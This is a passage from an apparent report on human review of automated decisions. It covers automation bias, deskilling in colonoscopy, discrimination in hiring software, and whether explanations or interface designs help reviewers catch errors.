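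Trainees' own accounts also suggest that people change their minds for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing the software's output sometimes said it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the software.

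Reviewers may also stop looking carefully. Psychologists have studied lapses of vigilance since 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. People missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Software can have a similar effect on people who are not tired. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that, on the cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times per second without it.

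Pesapane uses the eye-tracking data to explain the fall in detection, but they probably explain only part of it. Readers looked about 6% less often, while the share of these cancers they detected fell by almost half. Some readers may well have looked at a cancer and decided that an unmarked patch could not be serious. Telling those readers to look longer would not help.

### Rare errors and short time

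Good software makes few errors, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures similar to X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%.

Wolfe's group later found that when targets are rare, people can still distinguish them about as well (d' stays about the same), but their cut-off moves. A person who has said "nothing there" to 99 pictures needs stronger evidence to say anything else about the hundredth. Similarly, in the face-matching example, once nearly every match on the screen is true, a reviewer drifts towards the lower row of the table, where she catches 3 errors in 10 instead of 8.

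Most experiments on review contain far more errors than real work does. Nine of the 12 face pairs were false, 12 of the 40 later suggestions to the radiologists in 2023 were wrong, and the software in the English test was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. If errors had been as rare as they are in practice, reviewers would probably have caught a smaller share of them. But real patients and consequences might lead reviewers to catch more, so the overall difference can't be estimated reliably.

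One remedy is to remove easy cases, so that errors make up a larger share of the rest. Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), doubts that this changes much in cancer screening. If 0.4% of women have cancer and software clears half of all the women screened, the share among the rest rises only to 0.8%. The remedy is much more promising for a benefits office that sends its caseworkers 2,000 doubtful claims, 30% of them wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* says that such selection may also lower readers' threshold for flagging a case without their noticing. They would then catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms.

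Time pressure has a similar effect, because reviewers who have no time to consult the file have only the output to go on. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on decision aids, and they think that having time to inspect the records helped Allegheny County's workers. Software can also take up reviewers' time. In the English mammography test, AuntMinnie reports, the median reading took 25 seconds when the software marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. A radiologist with a fixed number of images to finish would have to make up those nine seconds on the unmarked ones, which include the cancers the software missed.

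### Do people lose the skill they need?

A reviewer who hardly ever does the task unaided may become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Four Polish centres began using it for some examinations in late 2021, and Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only the examinations done without it. Zhou (2025) summarises their results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

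Critics have offered several other explanations. The patients in the two periods differed, and statistical adjustment may not have removed the whole effect. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience can lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The researchers spoke of "a genuine change in behavior" in an interview with The Hospitalist.

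A Norwegian trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the shares of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

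| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was measurably worse afterwards than before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same, which is about what chance would produce. Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in study design. The Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline in Poland may therefore come from a habit of relying on the software's marks, which fades once the marks are gone.

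The Norwegian results have gaps too. Three of the inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase, and two years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill among beginners. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The evidence so far for a lasting loss of skill is weak. There is stronger evidence that people search differently while they are used to having help, which is the more pressing problem for a reviewer because her software is always on.

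### Bainbridge's ironies, and what training can change

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how these problems are connected in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave the parts they could not automate to people. Operators have to monitor a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. When it fails, they must take over after a long time without practice, in unusual conditions that demand more skill than routine ones. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators learn least from daily work.

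Bainbridge also observed that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same question about Allegheny County. Its workers could read the raw records because they had done so for years without a score, and workers hired after 2016 may not catch as many errors.

Training most clearly improves perception. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which untrained people matched unfamiliar faces better when told to concentrate on particular features, and trained facial examiners outperform ordinary people. But results depend on the method, and many organisations do not give staff time to compare faces feature by feature.

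Training can also counter the effect of rarity. Wolfe's group tried several ways to make people use a better cut-off when targets were rare, and most failed. The group succeeded by interrupting the task with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. People kept the better cut-off when they returned to the ordinary task. Practice on files with planted errors could have the same effect in a benefits office, provided that caseworkers get the answers immediately and the practice is repeated.

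Anchoring is harder to reduce. Experience helps, as the mammography results show, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the images wrongly when the advice was wrong. Warnings alone seem inadequate. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Pesapane says that, unlike fatigue, the bias is "invisible from the inside", and would rather teach habits, such as writing a line whenever the radiologist and the software disagree. Dratsch, quoted by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), suggests teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.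 De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which accountability reduced automation bias.

Training doesn't give reviewers more time or information. A caseworker may have only 90 seconds for a claim, or lack a payslip that the claimant never sent, and a loan officer can't know in advance who will default. An organisation has to address time pressure through staffing, and missing evidence by collecting it.

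Regular work without the software is the obvious way to preserve skill, and new staff could start with several months of it. But inexperienced doctors in Norway found growths in fewer examinations when they worked unaided, so a hospital that switched the software off to train them would probably miss some growths it could have removed.

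## Can a reviewer correct a discriminatory system?

Training can help a reviewer read a file more carefully, but a single file often contains no sign of discrimination. Suppose a haulage company uses software to choose between two finalists, a woman and a man, for each of eight office jobs. A different manager reviews each recommendation. For each job, the finalists score within a point of each other on the company's test.

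| Job | Woman's score | Man's score | Software recommends | Reason on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | 78 | 79 | Man | Higher test score |
| Buyer | 82 | 81 | Man | Two more years in the trade |
| Route planner | 75 | 75 | Man | Has led a team |
| Data analyst | 84 | 83 | Man | Knows the company's database |
| Dispatcher | 77 | 78 | Man | Higher test score |
| Training officer | 80 | 79 | Woman | Higher test score |
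| Estimator | 79 | 79 | Man | Longer in last job |
| Office manager | 81 | 82 | Man | Higher test score |

Each manager has good reason to accept the result, because one point on a test means little and experience is a sensible way to settle a near-tie. But men get seven of the eight jobs, even though the women's and men's scores both total 636. If gender made no difference, men would get seven or more of the jobs only about 3.5% of the time.

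The table also suggests how this happened. Whenever the man scored higher, the software relied on the score, but in two of the three pairs where the woman scored higher, it relied on something else. No manager could notice this, because each saw only one row. Even a manager who saw all eight rows could not say which of the seven recommendations to reverse, since none is clearly wrong.

Some discrimination is visible in a single case. If the software marks a woman down for an eleven-month gap in employment and her CV says she was on maternity leave, a manager who reads the CV can catch the error. Two large experiments tested whether reviewers resist biased advice in practice, and they had very different results.

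### Professionals who mostly went their own way

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had already asked about 500 members of the public to do two tasks. In one, people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan, saw it triple, and decided how much to repay.

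The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two models. The "generic" model used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

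The warning did not make participants more wary of the generic model. They followed the two models equally often, and those with the generic model rated it no less fair than the others rated theirs. But they didn't follow either model closely. Even when the overall grades differed by two steps, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Lenders who decided alone got back about 109 units on a loan of 100, no better than choosing at random. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives returns of 120 units for always following the generic model's advice and 115 for always following the fair model's. These figures probably overstate the software's advantage, because the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants.

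Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This fits the average participant well enough, but the generic model still shifted the results. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model, which also made participants less favourable to Italians. According to the full report, the shift against women occurred among male participants, and the model had less effect on female participants.

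Software that only weakly influences reviewers can still pass on its bias if it always favours the same group. Suppose a man and a woman compete for each of 1,000 jobs, and the software always recommends the man. If reviewers with no preference of their own follow its advice 55% of the time, men will get 550 of the jobs and women 450, even though the reviewers reject almost half of the recommendations.

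German participants favoured German applicants about as much with the fair model as without it. An employer could therefore buy software that ignores nationality and still end up with decisions that depend on nationality.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker asked whose perspective he was supposed to take, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way of preventing discrimination. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers suggest that a reviewer may notice a recommendation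 is discriminatory and still believe her job is to accept it, a problem that better training in spotting bias would not solve.

### Volunteers who followed closely

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant saw five candidates for a job and had four minutes to pick three. Two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped disguise the experiment's purpose and show which participants were paying attention.

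The researchers simulated the software's advice so that they could control its bias. In some rounds, participants saw no advice, or advice that favoured neither group. In others, the advice favoured one group, either completely or at moderate rates taken from tests of real language models.

With no advice or neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With biased advice, their preferences shifted towards the group it favoured. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

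| Advice | Chance that white candidates got most of the places |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 75% |
| Completely in favour of white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 25% |
| Completely in favour of the other group | 9% |

Participants had to leave out one of four equal candidates, so one group always got two places and the other got one. The 90% is the chance that the favoured group got two, not the share of recommendations that people followed. Someone who honestly considered the four men equal, and used the advice only to break the tie, would have favoured the recommended group every time and could have defended each choice, as the haulage company's managers could.

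Some participants resisted more than others. Among those who said the recommendations were not important to them, completely biased advice that matched familiar stereotypes, such as favouring white men for high-status jobs, changed choices by only 4% on average. Equally extreme advice that went against the stereotypes changed the same group's choices by 49%. They may have recognised the bias they had learned to expect and missed the other. Participants with hiring experience were not measurably less influenced by biased advice.

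Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before they screened the CVs. People sort words and pictures at speed, and differences in their reaction times indicate which ideas they link, here race and status. Participants who took the test first made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped. This is weaker evidence than University of Washington publicity implies when it reports a drop in bias and suggests that companies might use such tests in training. None of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant. The figure also averages over all the rounds, including those without biased advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped anyone resist the software. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices either, so if the test did help, it may just have reminded them about stereotypes.

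### Why the two groups behaved so differently

The experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect how far people follow advice.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Hiring and banking professionals | Members of an online panel |
| Pay | Depended on how a chosen applicant had performed | The same for everyone, $8.65 |
| Candidates | Pairs who could differ in age, education, income and interview score | Four men with equally good CVs |
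| Advice | A grade for each characteristic and an overall grade | Which candidates the software recommended |
| What participants knew | Whether the model used gender and nationality | That the researchers were comparing the software's choices with people's |

The equal CVs probably explain much of why participants followed the advice. When candidates are tied, following it saves time and doesn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. But when one applicant has the better education and the other the better interview, a participant who thinks one matters more has a reason to disagree with the grade.

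The detailed display may also have encouraged participants to disagree with the model. A professional who saw "female" graded down could object to that, or decide that the model gave too much weight to income, while a bare recommendation offers nothing specific to disagree with. But the detailed display did not help participants tell the fair model from the generic one, so it may have made them more likely to disagree without making them better at judging when to.

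Incentives are a less convincing explanation, because pay for results increased reliance on the algorithm in the Airbnb experiment. The professionals in Italy and Germany would also have earned more by following the grades, but they could not discover this because they never learned how their choices turned out.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time with the same people, so the explanations remain guesses. An employer can't assume that either the 55% or the 90% applies to its own staff. A hiring manager who compares four strong CVs at the end of a long day is in some ways closer to the volunteers in Washington's experiment.

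### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers might also accept biased advice only when it suits them, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc called selective adherence in 2023. In their experiments in the Netherlands, people were more inclined to follow advice about a person if it matched a stereotype about that person's group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had been made more alert by the then-recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

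Selective adherence is hard to tell apart from ordinary prejudice. Suppose a manager, left alone, chooses the man in 55% of near-ties, and a recommendation makes her five percentage points more likely to choose the recommended candidate. If the software recommends the man, she chooses him 60% of the time. If it recommends the woman, she chooses the woman 50% of the time. The advice has the same effect on her in both cases, but she seems to trust the software more when it favours men because she follows it more often then. To establish selective adherence, researchers have to compare her choices with what she would have done without advice.

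The Joint Research Centre's data allow roughly this comparison. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants beforehand which applicants they preferred, and these preferences influenced choices about as much with either model as without one. Participants followed the generic model more often when it agreed with them, but the effects of their own preference and the model's advice may simply have added together, as in the manager's case. The full report gives conflicting accounts of whether Germans or Italians moved further towards the model's preference for Germans, so it does not settle the matter.

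The distinction matters little to the applicant. In both cases, a reviewer and software that share a bias produce a worse outcome together than either would alone, and the reviewer's agreement makes the recommendation look independently confirmed.

### Recruiters who narrowed the gap

The best evidence that reviewers can reduce a disparity comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

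They measured how women fared with a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected

If recruiters contact 10% of the men in the database and 8% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines.

| Who selects | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates automatically | 0.699 |
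| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and then searched | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is fairer than either part. But the difference between the last two rows is small, and the recruiters chose which lists to check, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. Ratios varied by occupation, from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters checked the list more often for some occupations than others, that alone could produce the difference.

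A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters checked the software's list, its top candidates had a parity ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Review seems to have reduced the disparity here, by a little over a quarter of the gap to parity (a ratio of 1). The candidates the same recruiters then found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.876.

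It is unclear how recruiters did this. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, who could at most guess from the rest of the CV. Reading closely may also help. In the recommended lists, the ratio rose from 0.650 among the candidates recruiters saw to 0.743 among those whose details they opened and 0.791 among those they contacted. The software may also have learned its preferences from the years when recruiters still saw names and photographs. If so, today's recruiters are exposed to fewer sources of bias than the software was.

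These recruiters also had more freedom than the participants in either experiment. They could leave the list and look for someone better, whereas a manager with two finalists can only swap one for the other. But this freedom doesn't guarantee a fair result. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019), in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced bias in some professions, but not in those where people had strong preferences.

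Individual review can also matter when it does not change the totals. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, counts empathy as part of fairness. A rejected applicant may want someone to have read her explanation of the gap in her CV, even if the annual figures are well balanced.

### Reviewing single cases and auditing totals

An audit of totals starts from the other end. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men with similar qualifications apply to the haulage company in a year, and that it interviews 70 of the women and 100 of the men. The parity ratio is 0.7, and the gap between the two rates is 3 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is

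√(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A manager who handles 20 women and 20 men in a year would interview an average of 1.4 women and 2 men, a difference too small to notice.

The auditor, however, can't tell from the figures which women should have had an interview or what caused the disparity. Kaya and Bogers compared the candidates whom recruiters contacted with everyone in the database, not only with those qualified for each job, so part of the disparity they measured may come from differences in occupation or experience. Opposite disparities can also cancel out in the totals. A company that passed over women for telecommunications jobs and men for hairdressing jobs could report a ratio close to 1.

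An auditor also needs information, such as gender, that is better kept from the reviewer. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from taking it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer the gender of many candidates from their first names to measure the disparity. An employer can avoid this by collecting the information separately and showing it only to the auditor, although some applicants will not want to give it.

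EDPS (2025), a paper from the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, mentions audits after the decision as one way human judgement can help. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the decisions people make with the software and giving those people data on their own possible biases. Doing both is more demanding than testing the software alone. An auditor who checked only whether the Joint Research Centre's fair model used nationality would have passed it and missed the German participants' preference for Germans.

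A manager can also stop a discriminatory rejection before the applicant hears of it, whereas an annual audit finds the pattern after most of the applicants have taken other jobs. But the auditor can use what one manager notices. If she overrides a recommendation and records that the software counted maternity leave as a gap in employment, the auditor can search for every other woman it marked down for the same reason. The company can then correct the software and reopen those applications, including the ones whose reviewers saw nothing wrong.

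## Do explanations and interface changes help reviewers?

A manager can discover that the software counted maternity leave as a gap in employment only if her screen shows what it counted. Designers have therefore added explanations to outputs, hoping reviewers will notice errors. They have also changed the order and pace of reviews so that people have to think before they accept an output. Both approaches have worked in some experiments and failed in others, and much depends on how hard the output is to check.

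### What the reviewer can check

*The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) describes several common types of explanation. Feature weights rank the facts that most influenced an output. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most. Other methods pick out similar cases from the data. The table adds confidence figures, written reasons and links to source passages, which reviewers also often see.

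| On the screen | Example | Does it let the reviewer verify the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Monthly income counted most towards refusing the school cook's claim | No. They tell the caseworker which figure to check, but a wrong income can carry as much weight as a right one |
| Highlighted image region | A coloured patch on a mammogram | Partly. The radiologist can examine the patch, but it won't lead her to a cancer elsewhere |
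| Similar past cases | Three earlier claims that the agency refused | Partly. The caseworker can compare the files, if he can open them and the earlier decisions were right |
| Confidence figure | 94% | No. If the scores are calibrated, it suggests how carefully to look |
| Written reasons | "The claimant's regular income exceeds the limit" | Only if he can check each statement. Otherwise it mainly makes the refusal more convincing |
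| Link to a source passage | The income figure opens the June payslip | Yes, for whatever the passage can prove |

Jia and colleagues also describe counterfactual explanations, which explore "what if" questions. If the caseworker learns that the software would have recommended payment had the cook earned £300 less a month, he knows that the recommendation depends on her income. He still needs the payslip to check whether the income figure is right.

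Longer explanations are not necessarily better. Jia and colleagues cite research in which radiologists based their decisions on two to six cues and pathologists on one to four, and irrelevant information can make experts' decisions worse. A reviewer given a ranked list of 40 features may therefore miss the one that matters.

### Explanations that persuade

Many researchers expected poor explanations to help people notice wrong outputs. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. In earlier experiments, the software had usually been much more accurate than the people, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which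 people and software were about equally accurate.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw its recommendation and a confidence figure were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% when the words behind the recommendation were also highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure alone on any of the three tasks.

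With beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. With book reviews, however, explaining the recommendation improved people's accuracy on the software's mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided and may have learned to rely on the software less.

Better explanations did not help much either. When one of the researchers hand-picked the most convincing phrases in the beer and book reviews, people did not do significantly better than with the software's own highlights.

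### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed a reason for such disappointing results. A person who receives a recommendation can accept it, do the task herself, or use the explanation to check it. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives her no new reason to stop accepting. In simplified form, this is the cost rule for selecting cases, applied to the reviewer's own effort. She checks when

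p × b > c

where p is again the chance that the output is wrong, b is what catching an error is worth to her, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose that one output in ten is wrong and a caseworker would give up 20 minutes to catch an error. Checking is then worth up to two minutes of his time. If he has to spend nine minutes reading the whole file, he will accept the output. If a link takes him to the right line in 20 seconds, he will check it.

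Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from simulated software that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the software's route drawn on the maze. When the software was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, drawing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the route was drawn, because following a line is much easier than solving a big maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In a small follow-up test, the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

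Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the Airbnb experiment, by contrast, pay for performance increased reliance on an algorithm. The results may differ because maze-solvers could find the right answer by making an effort, whereas people guessing a rental price may have had no better option than trusting the algorithm.

Mazes are a favourable test, however, because the drawn route showed exactly where the software went wrong and anyone can recognise a wall. Software that counts the cook's arrears as regular pay can't highlight the relevant line, because it hasn't detected the mistake.

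### Reasons written by language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons explain why an answer might be right, but not necessarily how the model arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such reasons affect people who can check them.

The 308 participants answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with real AI products, and half were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both, and some with neither.

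| What came with the answer | Participants right when the model was right | Participants right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The catch rates in the right-hand column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation to them removed much of the benefit when the model was wrong.

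The best choice for a workplace depends on how often the model is right. At these rates, showing sources alone produces more correct answers than showing sources with an explanation only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and most organisations would not use such a poor model. An organisation that reviews outputs mainly to catch rare but serious errors might still prefer sources alone and accept more false overrides.

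Sources can't help much unless people read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants were right in 37.0% of the cases where they clicked and 24.2% of the cases where they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims. Kim and colleagues warn that such links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

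Written explanations sometimes helped participants spot errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One, about Brazil, included population figures that put the country's share closer to half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. If newer models produce fewer contradictory explanations, reviewers will have this clue less often, even when the answers are wrong.

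A complete argument may also be easier to check than a fragment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which people accepted wrong answers less often when shown a partial solution than when shown no explanation, and least often when shown a complete solution. Explanations also helped the radiologists in the Milan experiment, perhaps because they could check them against the image at a glance.

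### Designs that make people think first

Changes to the interface can also make a reviewer engage with a case before accepting the output. Researchers call these changes cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Results there were mixed even before AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses, and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

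Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to software recommendations. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Simulated software suggested what to replace, and was wrong a quarter of the time. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once, in one version with a confidence figure when the software was unsure. The three forcing designs were:

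- participants chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- the suggestion appeared after a 30-second wait
- the suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button to see it

The results below are for meals the software got wrong, and they cover only the first part of the task, finding the ingredient to replace.

| Design | Right answer | Followed the software's wrong answer | Some other wrong answer |
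|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forcing design | 27% | 48% | 26% |

On meals where the software was wrong, forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no software found the right ingredient in 49% of these meals. Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with the ordinary designs (56%) and the forcing designs (57%). Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing designs also made people follow correct suggestions less often. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a delay.

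Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants who liked or trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong, but that is a correlation between individuals, not a comparison of designs. People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, but average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often did not differ significantly. Staff who have to use a system all day may be less patient than volunteers who used it for 15 minutes.

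The benefits also varied with "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the software was wrong, forcing designs helped people high and low in this trait find the right ingredient. But only those high in it got significantly better at the whole task, which also included choosing the best replacement. The reviewers most inclined to accept outputs without thinking may therefore benefit least.

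Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, and that this was particularly true of people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing designs may even worsen automation bias. The radiologists in Milan also gained little from recording a verdict first.

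In the meal experiments, someone who looks harder at the plate can see rice that the software overlooked. Reviewers in the violence-risk experiments have no such way to check whether a patient will become violent next year, so thinking longer may just give them more time to find reasons to agree with the recommendation. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody has run the same designs on both kinds of task.

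There is less evidence about requiring reviewers to write down their reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits the 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely less on AI if they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but the 2021 study did not report testing such a design. Written reasons may still be useful as a record, but an organisation shouldn't assume that requiring them raises the catch rate.

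Software can also present evidence against its own recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar design, which highlighted the best evidence for the software's second most likely answer as well as its first when its confidence was low. People agreed with these low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A counter-argument can make a reviewer suspicious without showing her the right answer. This design would also not have helped with the cook's claim, because the software refused it with 94% confidence and so would have shown no counter-argument.

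Forcing designs also take time. In an office with 500 claims a day, a 30-second wait on each claim adds 250 minutes a day, more than two-thirds of one caseworker's daily reviewing time. The delay is meant to give the caseworker time to read the payslips, and the office loses less time if he does so.

### An assistant for default judgments

Courts in the United States issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. In Los Angeles County, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the claim is sound. They handle up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a case involves around 55 pages and over a dozen legal requirements.

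*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts to collect them. It found that 4% had major defects, such as a claim filed too late, that should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

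Together with the court's judges and attorneys, they designed an assistant that checks each requirement in steps:

1. Software converts the court files to text and finds the pages most relevant to the requirement.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
3. A program searches for each quotation in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards anything it can't find.
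4. The model uses only the remaining passages to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

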